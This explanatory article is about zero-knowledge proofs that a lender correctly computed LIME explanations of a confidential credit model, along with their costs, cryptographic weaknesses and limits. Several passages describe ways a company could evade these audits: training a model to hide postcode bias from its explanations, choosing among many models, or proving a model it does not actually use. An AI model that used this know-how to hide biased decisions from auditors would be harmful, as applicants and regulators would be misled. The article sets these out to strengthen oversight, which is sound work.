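The bank supplies v = −1, and g(−1) = 2.5. The minimum of l therefore can't be below 2.5, and l(1.9) is within 0.005 of that minimum. The difference l(w) − g(v) is the *duality gap*. Calculating it takes a few multiplications, and the check works even if nobody knows the best w.

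A badly chosen v can't help a dishonest bank pass the check, though it could make an honest bank fail. With v = −0.9, the dual is only 2.295, so even the perfect answer, w = 2, would appear to be up to 0.205 above the minimum. To find a good v, ExpProof starts from the errors of the fitted line and shrinks them to fit the allowed range. In the example, 1.9 misses the target of 3 by −1.1, which shrinks to −1.

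For n neighbours, the two functions are

l(w) = ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n) + α‖w‖₁ and g(v) = −(n/2)‖v‖² − v·y.

The rows of X are the neighbours, y holds the model's outputs for them, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Every entry of Xᵀv must be between −α and α. The proof succeeds if l(w) − g(v) is at most a tolerance ε, which Yadav and colleagues set at 0.001.

### How much room does the tolerance leave?

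In the one-coefficient case, the gap is ½(w − 2)², so a tolerance of 0.001 accepts any w from about 1.955 to 2.045. That range is narrow, but the same tolerance accepts a wider range in LIME because its neighbours are much closer together.

In the researchers' tests with Gaussian sampling, the neighbours had a standard deviation of 0.2 in each input, and most inputs were measured in units of their typical spread across customers. If the inputs vary independently and all neighbours count equally, changing one coefficient by c increases l by ½ × 0.2² × c² = 0.02c². A bank could therefore move a coefficient towards zero by up to √(0.001/0.02), or about 0.22, and still pass.

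A coefficient of 0.2 is large if the model's output is a probability, because raising the input by its typical spread then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of approval. The bank could set this coefficient to zero, removing the input from the explanation, and the proof would still be valid.

A tolerance of 0.00001 would reduce the room from 0.22 to about 0.02. The bank would then need more decimal places, because coarse rounding can make a strict tolerance impossible to meet.

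Yadav and colleagues recommend that customers or regulators set ε, independently of the model's weights and the dataset. They are clearly right about who should set it, since a company could choose a very loose tolerance for itself. But whoever sets ε should also consider how far apart the neighbours are and the scale of the model's output. A better rule might limit the error in the coefficients, since the customer sees those.

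### When every neighbour gets the same answer

LIME can return an empty explanation if the applicant is far from the pass mark. The bank's applicant scores 58 and needs 78. Suppose the neighbours' incomes and balances are each within $2,000 of the applicant's. Their scores then run from 52 to 64, and the bank would refuse them all. If LIME is given only approvals and refusals, the best line through them is flat and every coefficient is zero. The bank could prove that it computed this explanation correctly, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

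BorderLIME avoids this by first looking for a nearby point with the opposite decision, then running LIME around that point. Earlier researchers had proposed a similar search that tests random points in larger and larger shells around the customer. Proving such a search would take a great many model outputs, so Yadav and colleagues search along straight lines instead:

1. Draw a few random directions.
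2. Starting from the customer, take steps of a fixed length δ in each direction until the decision changes or the search reaches a maximum number of steps.
3. Of the points where the decision changed, keep the one closest to the customer.
4. Run LIME around that point.

Suppose each step is $1,000, one direction raises only the balance, and another raises only the income. The decision changes after 10 steps in the first direction, at a balance of $14,000, and after 20 in the second, at an income of $70,000. BorderLIME would run LIME around the first of these points, where some neighbours pass and others fail, so both income and balance can get coefficients. The closest passing point overall has an income of $54,000 and a balance of $12,000, and is about $8,900 away, compared with $10,000 for the point BorderLIME used. The search would come near it only if one of its directions happened to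 lead toward it.

If the steps are too long, the search can jump over a narrow band of approvals. Yadav and colleagues base δ on the *stability radius*, the largest distance within which no customer's decision changes. They estimated this radius by trying six values from 0.01 to 0.15 and keeping the smallest one for which the search succeeded for all 50 test customers. They suggest a company could instead prove a valid radius once, before taking any applications.

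The search greatly increases the computation needed for the proof. The researchers started with five directions and up to 250 steps in each, which could add 1,250 model outputs to prove. They then reduced the number of directions as far as they could.

### What a proof costs

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets: Adult (census data on incomes, 14 inputs), Credit (credit card defaults, 23 inputs) and German Credit (20 inputs). Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, or roughly 700 weights for Credit, and their random forests had five or six decision trees. They averaged the results over 50 customers, with 300 neighbours and K = 5, on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory.

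For the neural networks, the slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, and no proof was larger than about 13 KB. The table compares LIME with BorderLIME when both use Gaussian sampling and give all neighbours equal weight.

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
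| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

A lender could afford this. One that issues 50,000 refusals a year would need one such server for about 41 days a year to prove LIME explanations for the neural network, or 168 days with BorderLIME. If renting the server costs $3 an hour, each proof costs about 6 cents with LIME or 24 cents with BorderLIME, far less than paying an expert to check the letter.

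The researchers also measured how often LIME's simple model agreed with the real one on 1,000 points near each customer. Agreement differed little between versions of LIME, so a company can generally choose one that takes little computation to prove. Giving close neighbours more weight made hardly any difference because, with LIME's default width and neighbours this close, a typical neighbour has a weight of about 0.93, compared with 1 for a point identical to the customer. Gaussian sampling did slightly better than uniform sampling on Credit, which has the most inputs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Gaussian sampling with equal weights is probably the most practical version.

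BorderLIME's explanations agreed with the model as well as standard LIME's did, and sometimes better. The type of sampling mattered more for BorderLIME. On Adult and German Credit, uniform sampling needed three times as many neighbours to match Gaussian sampling.

Using 5,000 neighbours instead of 300 improved agreement on all three datasets, but a proof would have to cover all 5,000. If proving time rises in proportion to the number of neighbours, proving the samples and model outputs alone would take about 18 minutes for the small network.

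To see which step takes longest, the researchers timed each one separately on Credit, using the most expensive version of standard LIME:

| Layers in the network | Sampling | Checking the line | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 seconds | 60 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 10 | 24 seconds | 60 seconds | 108 seconds |
| 20 | 25 seconds | 61 seconds | 179 seconds |
| 40 | 26 seconds | 62 seconds | 319 seconds |

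For the smallest network, these times add up to about 125 seconds, more than the 1.5 minutes for a complete proof, perhaps because proving the steps separately repeats some work. Checking the line takes the most time for this network, even with the duality gap. For larger networks, proving the model outputs takes the most time, so faster ways to prove them would also speed up ExpProof.

Language models are still far too large for this approach. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that an existing system took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores to prove a 64-token response, about 1,600 times as long as generating it. Proving 300 such responses one after another would take about 12 hours. Yadav and colleagues cite a time of 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 300 outputs would take about three days.

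### Is the cryptography still safe?

ExpProof's soundness depends on the tools it uses. It makes its commitments with KZG, a scheme named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. KZG turns the secret numbers into a polynomial and commits to its value at a hidden point, τ. A one-time setup publishes encrypted powers of τ, so anyone can make a commitment without learning τ.

The scheme fails if the bank knows τ. Suppose τ is 2 and the bank commits to the weights 3 and 2 through the polynomial 3 + 2x, whose value at 2 is 7. The polynomial 5 + x also has the value 7 there, so the bank could later claim that its weights had been 5 and 1. It can't deliberately choose such a polynomial without knowing τ. The setup usually involves many people, so that τ stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their share.

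The encryption of τ must also be secure, and a warning reported in December 2026 may be relevant. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, said today's computers can attack a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. The foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds, but it considers ordinary Ethereum wallets safe.

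Tornado Cash's proofs use an elliptic curve called BN254, as do ezkl's KZG commitments. If the weakness is in the curve, an attacker might be able to work out τ from the published setup, and a bank could then forge an ExpProof proof for any explanation. ExpProof may be unaffected if the weakness is in another part of Tornado Cash. Until this is clear, nobody should rely on an ExpProof system that uses BN254. ExpProof's design doesn't depend on this curve, so developers could switch to a stronger one, though they would have to measure the costs again.

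An attack on the curve would also weaken older evidence. A bank could then forge a proof for a decision it made in 2025, so an applicant would need to show when they received the original proof.

Poseidon has held up better. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) describes a programme in which the Ethereum Foundation paid researchers to attack it. Poseidon mixes its input in a series of full rounds and simpler partial rounds. By May 2026, researchers had claimed prizes for partly inverting weakened versions of the variant that works on numbers of about 256 bits. Those versions had up to nine partial rounds, while the standard one has more than 50. An attack on the successor, Poseidon2, reduced its safety margin but did not break its recommended settings.

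Later results haven't broken the recommended settings of Poseidon either. Sanso and Vitto (2026), in *Top Gun*, introduced a new kind of attack but described those settings as intact. According to Ivezic, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack, but the gain was less than tenfold.

*Midpoint Reset* (Jo, 2026), published in August 2026, gives a collision (two inputs with the same output) for a version of Poseidon with all 28 rounds. But the attacker has to choose part of the function, the matrix that mixes the numbers, after seeing its other constants. The customer's software can prevent this by accepting only the standard version. A collision would also be of little help to a bank that wants to pick its neighbours, because the bank would have to control the output for a sum that includes the applicant's random number.

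The Ethereum Foundation nevertheless decided in August to drop Poseidon from its plans for the blockchain. Newer proof systems can prove ordinary hash functions so quickly that Poseidon's special design no longer offers much advantage. Ivezic reports that one prototype proves about 42,100 steps of SHA-256 per second on a single processor core. A future version of ExpProof might therefore be able to generate its neighbours with SHA-256, which researchers have studied for 25 years.

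Software errors may be a more immediate danger than attacks on the mathematics. In most practical systems, the prover replaces the verifier's random questions with a hash of everything sent so far. If the programmers leave a value out of that hash, a dishonest prover can change that value after learning the questions. Ivezic reports that the security firm OtterSec found this error in six proof systems in March 2026. Independent experts should check the code of ExpProof, ezkl and Halo2 before customers rely on ExpProof.

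### Proofs for other kinds of explanation

*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) describes another proof of an explanation, for images. In its hypothetical example, landowners earn carbon credits by keeping their land planted. A neural network compares two satellite images and scores how well the vegetation has lasted. If the landowner disputes the result, a jury can ask for a heatmap showing which parts of the image influenced the score. Esposito and colleagues submitted the paper in July 2024, a year before the ICML conference, so their work developed alongside ExpProof.

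The explanation method, Score-CAM, begins with *activation maps*, which show where the network's internal filters responded to the image. It masks the image with each map in turn, measures how the score changes, and combines the maps into a heatmap, giving more weight to those that raised the score. The company proves that the network gave the stated scores for the masked images and that it combined the maps correctly. A program on the blockchain can check both claims.

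The company extracts the activation maps outside the proof and publishes only a hash of them. The hash shows only that the company didn't change the maps later, though Esposito and colleagues treat it as an easy way to verify them. A dishonest company could invent the maps, hash them and still prove that it computed the later steps correctly. The proof of correct computation is therefore less complete than ExpProof's.

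It also takes a lot of processor time and storage. For a test network with only 463 parameters and three activation maps, merging the proofs of its outputs into one took 7,950 seconds (about 2.2 hours) of processor time on a laptop and required a 35 GB key file. Computing the heatmap without a proof took about 4 seconds, and checking the merged proof took 0.44 seconds.

Esposito and colleagues compared the proof with letting each juror compute the heatmap. They found that the proof would save effort overall only with about 2,250 jurors, and called it uneconomical. But jurors need the network's weights to compute the heatmap, so they can't do so when the model is confidential.

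In their test, the second image showed fewer plants, but the small network gave the pair a similarity score of 0.604. A score above 0.5 counts as similar, so the network was wrong. A valid proof would show only that the network had given this score.

No published system appears to prove a **counterfactual explanation** of a confidential model. The closest work, *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025), lets an applicant retrieve the nearest accepted case from a company's database without revealing their own inputs. Its purpose is to protect the applicant's privacy, not to prove that the model would accept the retrieved case.

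That proof should take little computing time. To show that a balance of $14,000 would be enough, the bank has to prove two model outputs, the original refusal and the new approval. Scaramuzza and colleagues needed less than a second to prove each output of a small model.

Proving that no smaller change would be enough is much harder, because the bank would have to rule out every closer point. The bank could instead prove the weaker claim that it followed a fixed search procedure and reported the closest successful point it found. BorderLIME's proof already covers such a search. Yadav and colleagues keep that point private, but a company could reveal it as a counterfactual, though this would disclose more about the model.

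**SHAP** also appears to lack a system that proves its explanations. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines zero-knowledge proofs with Shapley values, but uses them to value each seller's training data.

The parts of ExpProof could probably be adapted to the sampling version of SHAP. The bank would start from a randomly chosen reference customer, change that customer's inputs to the applicant's one at a time in a random order, and record how the output changes each time. With 20 inputs, each order takes 21 model outputs, so 100 orders take 2,100, about seven times as many as ExpProof proves now. At the speed Yadav and colleagues measured for their smallest network, proving them would take about five minutes. The bank wouldn't need the duality-gap check, because SHAP only averages the changes. But it would have to commit to its reference customers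 in advance, since a different reference group can change which reason comes first.

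## What can a valid proof still miss, and which further proofs would help?

A valid ExpProof proof doesn't show how the bank obtained its model or whether the model is fair. It also can't show that the bank's real decision came from the model.

### A model trained to look harmless

Yadav and colleagues concede that a company can train a model to make biased decisions and still give innocuous explanations. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to minimize errors on past cases, but the company can add a penalty that grows whenever a sensitive input, such as postcode, ranks high in an explanation. The resulting weights keep postcode out of the explanations but still let it influence decisions. Every proof about these explanations is valid because the committed model really does produce them.

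They point to a *proof of training* as the remedy. The bank commits to its training data D and its model M, then proves that M = Train(D), where Train is a published training procedure. A bank that secretly added the penalty would have followed a different procedure, so its model should fail the check.

The first practical systems were slow. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression model in 2023, and Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues did the same for neural networks in 2024 with a system called Kaizen. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the running times. Garg's system needed ten minutes to prove the training of a model with about 1,000 parameters, plus an hour to make the commitments. Kaizen needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. Training takes many steps, and proving 1,000 of them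 would take about ten days.

Lenders more often use decision trees, and proofs for these have become practical. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) present a way to prove that an XGBoost model, which consists of many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, was trained correctly. They tested the method on records of about 30,000 credit card customers with 23 inputs. Proving the whole training of 100 trees on one processor thread took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower connection.

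ZKBoost saves work by checking the finished trees instead of growing them again. It runs every past borrower through each tree and records where they end up. It uses these records to calculate how much each possible split would have reduced the errors, then checks that the bank's model uses the best one at each point in the tree. Because the finished trees already determine the errors each tree had to correct, ZKBoost can check all the trees in parallel.

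The bank and the verifier have to exchange messages throughout the proof, totaling 61 GB for the credit card data. The proof therefore convinces a regulator who takes part, but customers can't check it afterwards. The bank would also have to use a version of XGBoost that works with whole numbers. Its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the usual version's.

### Honest training on dishonest data

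A proof of training shows that the model results from the training data, but the bank chooses that data. If it wanted a model that gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes, it could leave out the borrowers from those areas who repaid their loans, then run the published procedure exactly. It could also build the manipulated model first, use it to decide on many invented applicants, and commit to those decisions as its training data. Standard training might then produce a close copy of the manipulated model, and the proof would still be valid.

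The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial answer called ZkAudit. The company first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask the company to prove the result of any calculation on the data or weights. For example, a regulator could ask for the default rate in each postcode and compare it with a credit bureau's figures. This would expose the missing borrowers, but only if the regulator asked about postcodes and had reliable figures.

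An auditor can avoid the question of data by testing the finished model. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves test results, not training. The company first commits to its model, then the auditor chooses the test cases, and the company proves how well the committed model does on them. If the company knew the cases before committing, it could prepare the model for them.

For the refused loan, the auditor could choose 1,000 pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and require a proof of each decision. At the speed Scaramuzza and colleagues measured for small models, proving these 2,000 outputs would take 13 to 23 minutes. Training can keep postcode out of the explanations, but if a postcode rule affects many decisions, the decisions would still differ within some pairs. A regulator who suspects a particular kind of discrimination would probably learn more from this test than from a proof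 of training, but the test wouldn't reveal a bias that nobody thought to check for.

### A model picked from many

A bank can also train hundreds of models honestly and keep the one it likes best. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that a company can often get the decision it wants about a particular person by choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy. Each may come from an ordinary training run and so would pass a proof of training.

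Chou and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, **registering the search in advance**. Before training, the bank would publish the types of model, settings and random seeds it will try, and the rule for picking the winner. Drug companies already have to register their statistical analyses before a trial. Chou and colleagues consider registration cheap and straightforward for a one-off analysis, such as expert evidence in a court case. It suits a bank less well, because companies keep updating their models and may change what the models are meant to predict. Their review of 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, found no field that requires such registration.

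The bank could follow such a plan without revealing the losing models. It would commit to every candidate, prove that it trained each one as planned, and prove that the published rule selects the winner. With 100 candidates, the training proofs alone would take about 36 hours at ZKBoost's speed, which would be practical for a bank to do once a year.

But the bank could run the search in secret first and then register a plan that leads to the model it wants. To prevent this, the bank could register the plan before the last few months of training data exist. It could also agree to take its random seeds from a public lottery draw held after registration.

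**Dated versions** are easier to introduce. If the bank has retrained its model by the time a customer complains about a refusal, it could pick a new model that happens to justify the old decision. Chou and colleagues want companies to keep every version, so that people can examine the model that made the decision in dispute. If the bank publishes a dated commitment to each version, it can't substitute another later. This needs no new cryptography, and it would have helped the SCHUFA claimants.

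A company could also use a published general-purpose model for tables of data. Such models have fewer settings to adjust, so the company has less room to choose a convenient result. It would still decide which of its records to give the model as examples.

### A true explanation of an unfair model

Suppose the bank's model subtracts points for certain postcodes, and LIME correctly lists postcode as the second reason. The proof is valid even if the rule amounts to ethnic discrimination. The bias may be harder to see if the model relies on several ordinary inputs correlated with ethnicity. Researchers have therefore built separate proofs of fairness.

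| System | What it certifies | Largest model reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | The model treats people similar to this customer alike, whatever their sex or race | 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per customer |
| OATH (2024) | The gap between two groups of real customers is below a limit | 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds when a customer applies, and 9.7 seconds per customer for the later audit |
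| FairZK (2025) | The gap between two groups can't exceed a stated bound, given some population statistics | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds in total |

**FairProof**, another system led by Yadav, is the only one of the three that certifies something about an individual's case. From it, the applicant could learn that the bank would also have refused a similar person of another sex. Its main weakness is the amount of computation it needs, even for a network with 130 parameters, which is smaller than the small ones in ExpProof's tests.

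**OATH** checks whether the bank approves two groups at similar rates. As Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) explain in *OATH*, a company could otherwise pass a fairness test by choosing an easy dataset or by using a different model for its customers. The system works in three stages:

1. The bank commits to its model and proves that it is fair on a private dataset.
2. Customers apply as usual, and the auditor receives a commitment to each application.
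3. The auditor later has the bank prove a random sample of its answers, and prove that the gap among its customers is below the limit.

The customers' commitments stop the bank from altering their applications before the audit. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that OATH's sampling reduces the number of answers to prove from one million to 7,600. If the bank had falsified one answer in 1,000, a random sample of that size would have a 99.95% chance of including at least one false answer.

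OATH's times are averages over all the customers who applied, so they aren't directly comparable with FairZK's total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would take about four days to prove the fairness of a network with 62,000 parameters.

**FairZK** is faster because it uses the model's weights and a few statistics, such as the average income of men and of women, instead of running the model on anyone. With the bank's simple score, if men on average earn $6,000 more than women and have $1,000 more in their accounts, their average score must be 1 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 8 points higher. For a neural network, FairZK calculates how much each layer could enlarge such differences, which gives an upper limit on the gap in the final output.

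A low limit on the gap is good evidence that the average outputs are close, but a high one doesn't prove that the model is unfair, because the real gap may be much smaller. The statistics also have to describe the people who apply. Census figures may not, because a bank's applicants can differ from the general population.

FairZK limits the difference between the groups' average outputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Approvals can still be unequal if the bank lends only above a cut-off. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.50 the bank would lend to all of the men and none of the women. A regulator should therefore also ask for a proof about approvals, as OATH provides.

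The proof of fairness and the proof of the explanation must refer to the same model. If the two systems use different kinds of commitment, the bank also has to prove that both commitments contain the same weights.

### The commitment, the inputs and the final decision

A proof starts from a commitment and a set of inputs and ends with the model's output. The bank can mislead the applicant at either end without breaking the cryptography.

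**A bank may show different customers different commitments.** A public register could prevent this, but it would have to show everyone the same entries and never delete any. Each entry would need the product, the commitment, and the dates on which the bank started and stopped using the model. The register should also allow only one model per product at a time, or state a public rule for which customers get which model. Otherwise the bank could register a special model for certain applicants. Computers can easily compare copies of the register, so the main obstacles are finding a trustworthy body to run it and passing a law that makes lenders use it.

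**The inputs may be wrong.** If the bank records the applicant's balance as $400 instead of $4,000, it can still prove that the model refused the application based on these inputs. The applicant can spot this error because they know their own balance, but they can't spot errors in a credit report they have never seen. The credit bureau could digitally sign each report, and the proof could include a check of the signature. This would show that the bank used the report it received, but not that the report was true. Signed repayment records would also make it harder for a bank to invent borrowers for its training data.

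**Something other than the model may have made the decision.** Suppose a fraud filter rejects an application before the model sees it. The bank then runs the model anyway, finds that the model would also have refused, and sends a valid proof with the model's reasons. To detect this, an auditor needs a record created at the time of the decision. It should list the commitment, the inputs, the model's output, the final decision, and every rule or employee that changed the result. If the bank sent a digest of these records to the register each day, it couldn't rewrite them after a complaint.

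ZKMLOps, the workflow that Scaramuzza and colleagues proposed in October 2025, would organise some of this evidence. Before an audit, a software architect and a machine-learning engineer write down its purpose, the stage of the model's life to examine, the item to check (a dataset, a model or a measurement such as accuracy), and the proof method. The software then fetches the stored files, runs the proof and tracks each step. It can prove, for example, that an approved model produced a particular output from approved input data.

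In the loan case, the approved model could be the one in the public register, and the approved input could be the applicant's data with the bureau's signed report. An auditor would still have to compare the proved output with the decision the applicant received. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall that Volkswagen's software behaved differently during emissions tests. A bank could similarly produce proofs on request for a model it doesn't use to make decisions.

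Cryptography can't verify a reason that exists only in somebody's mind. If an employee refuses a loan out of prejudice but enters "incomplete documents" as the reason, the record will preserve the falsehood.

### How far do proofs scale?

No published system appears to prove an explanation of a large model. Even a lender's model with 100 trees would be nearly twenty times as large as the forests in ExpProof's tests. But other researchers can now prove the outputs of large language models much faster than before, and a LIME explanation is computed mostly from model outputs.

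Solberg (2026) presents one of the newest systems in *Sable* and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Speed on one graphics chip | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second | About 111 tokens per second |
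| Size of proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| What it checks | The whole reply | One token by default |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and one proof of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable suits only models with public weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak the weights of a confidential model.

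FlashProve hides the weights, so it is a better starting point for explanations. For a text, LIME creates neighbours by leaving out words. If the model answers "approve" or "refuse" with a single token, FlashProve's default check covers what LIME needs from each neighbour. If the application text fills the 1,024 tokens that FlashProve handles at a time, proving the answers for 300 neighbours would take about 46 minutes, compared with 12 hours to three days on older systems.

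This estimate leaves out the proof that the bank chose the neighbours and fitted the line correctly. Somebody would have to connect that proof to the same commitment. The applicant might also have to download about 5.6 GB, unless the bank could merge the 300 proofs.

FlashProve also limits how many times a company can use one commitment, because its secrecy guarantee holds for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 texts per batch, this allows about 53,000 explanations. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes the limit by hiding the values in each proof with fresh random numbers. But it needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick.

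Sable and FlashProve both prove the computations of a version of the model that works with whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. As with ExpProof, the company would have to use the converted model for its real decisions.

Other recent results are more modest. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a much older and smaller model, took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that several machines can share the work. It estimates two minutes for a model the size of GPT-2 by extrapolating from measurements on much narrower layers. zkLLMPoT's time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters is the sum of separately measured operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

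Yadav and colleagues suggest designing explanation methods that take little computation to prove. *ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to a related problem, proving how much each supplier's data contributes to a model. Its method sorts the records into groups and counts how many fall into each, instead of comparing every pair of records. It produced proofs 12.6 to 68.1 times faster than specialised alternatives. The method values training data and doesn't explain decisions, but an explanation method could save time in a similar way.

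### Checking a sample of the calculation

A company can also save time by proving less. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe IMMACULATE, a system that gives full proofs for a random sample of a model's answers and only records the rest. This may deter a company from cheating, but most customers would receive no proof of their own.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a small part of every answer. A neural network computes each of its intermediate values from the values in the layer before. The company commits to all of them, and the customer's software then makes a few random checks:

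1. It picks one value in the final layer.
2. It asks for the weights and earlier values that produced this value, and repeats the calculation.
3. It picks one of those earlier values and checks it in the same way.
4. It continues until it reaches the customer's own inputs.

Checking isolated values would be less reliable than checking a path from the output back to the inputs, because such a path has to pass through the later layers. When Anchuri and colleagues compared different models, the discrepancies usually appeared only in those layers, so a random check in an early layer would often find nothing wrong.

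Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof of an answer from Llama-2-7B. In the experiments, no model that behaved very differently from the promised one passed the check. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed.

The guarantee is much weaker than a full proof's. It protects only against a company that uses a substantially different model, but a bank that wants to remove one reason from a list may need to change only a few outputs slightly. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values. A regulator bound to secrecy could use the method in this form, but a bank couldn't offer it to every applicant and keep its model confidential.

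## Is a correctly computed explanation faithful, and can the customer use it?

A proof can show that the bank ran LIME on the model it used to refuse the loan, but LIME may still have described that model badly. The usual test, which Yadav and colleagues also used, measures how often LIME's simple model gives the same prediction as the real one at random points near the applicant's data.

### How 97% agreement can mean nothing

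The bank would also refuse most people who resemble a refused applicant. If the test points vary around the applicant with a standard deviation of $4,750 in both income and balance, only about 3% reach the pass mark of 78. An explanation that predicts "refused" for everyone therefore agrees with the model about 97% of the time but gives the applicant no information. An explanation that ranked age first would agree just as often if its simple model never predicted an approval.

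*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) notes this imbalance and compares predicted probabilities instead of decisions. Probabilities carry more information, but a constant answer can still score well if the model's probabilities hardly vary near the applicant.

A better remedy is to compare the explanation with one that does no work. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines

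skill = 1 − D(explanation) / D(reference),

where D is the average squared difference from the model's output and the reference gives everyone the same constant answer. For yes-or-no decisions, D is simply the share of points on which the two disagree. Always predicting "refused" has a skill of 0, because it is the reference. An explanation that disagrees on 1.5% of points instead of 3% has a skill of 0.5, and one that disagrees on 6% has a skill of −1. The measure R², which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses, also turns negative when an explanation does worse than a constant.

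The result still depends on where the test points lie. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a simple model around each. The average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the points the simple models were supposed to explain. About 4% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) had found the same pattern for LIME on similar data.

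Some test points also describe people who can't exist. On census data, two common ways of drawing neighbours produced points that broke physical limits about 73% of the time, for example by having negative capital gains. In a separate test on 250 people from that data, Burger found that changing how LIME draws its neighbours altered its coefficients without a comparable change in agreement. Two explanations can therefore give different reasons and be about equally faithful.

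### Could the company prove faithfulness?

The bank could prove a statement of this form: the committed model and this explanation reach at least this score, by this measure, on 1,000 random points from this region. Somebody would have to fix each part of it:

- **The region** should contain approvals as well as refusals, and only people who could exist. It should also be about as wide as the changes the applicant could make.
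- **The measure** should compare the explanation with a constant answer, as Burger's skill does.
- **The threshold** could be a skill of 0.5, but no formula says what is good enough.

A regulator should choose all three. If the bank chose them, it could pick a region so small that it contains only refusals, where an empty explanation agrees with the model 100% of the time.

If the bank knew the test points in advance, it could look for an explanation that does well on exactly those points. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, suggest deriving test data from a public random value, such as a lottery draw, that nobody knows until the model is fixed. For a single letter, the applicant's software could send a new random number after receiving the explanation.

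Researchers have already designed proofs of measured scores. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), a company commits to its model and a reference dataset, proves that it computed the model's predictions on that dataset correctly, and shows whether the predicted probabilities match the actual outcomes closely enough to meet a public threshold. A faithfulness proof would compare the model's predictions with the explanation's predictions instead of the actual outcomes. At the speed Yadav and colleagues measured for their small network, a proof covering 1,000 test points would take about 3.7 minutes, in addition to the time needed to prove the explanation.

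Couteau and colleagues reduce the work by having the company evaluate all the test points itself while the auditor checks only a few of its answers. If the bank overstates its agreement by at least five percentage points, at least 5% of its answers are false, so 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Their method assumes that the auditor can query a model that doesn't change. For a secret model, the bank could commit to all 1,000 answers and then prove only the 60 that the applicant's software picks, which would take about 13 seconds.

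A proved score is an estimate. If the explanation agrees with the model on 95% of 1,000 points, the true share in the region is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that calculating the exact error among only those people to whom the explanation gives the same score as the customer is PP-hard, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist. The average error over the whole region is much easier to estimate and can be used to set an upper limit on the error in this group. If the average error is 2% and the group makes up 10% of the region, the error within the group is at most 20%.

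A faithfulness proof would work for any explanation, even one a loan officer wrote by hand, because it tests the explanation and not the method that produced it. But if two lists of reasons both pass, the bank can send whichever it prefers. A proof that the bank ran LIME with settings fixed in advance removes that choice, but the explanation may still fit the model poorly, so an applicant would need both proofs.

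An honest bank would sometimes fail the test. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that LIME's explanations are the best possible by one common measure of local fit. If LIME's linear explanation fails, other linear explanations probably will too. The bank should then tell the applicant that no simple list of reasons describes the model well, and offer a counterfactual instead.

### Why an explanation rarely overturns a decision

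An explanation can match a model closely even if the model's predictions are wrong. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, approximated neural networks with simpler models and found that some close approximations predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. An applicant who thinks a refusal was a mistake needs to know whether the decision was right, as well as how the model reached it.

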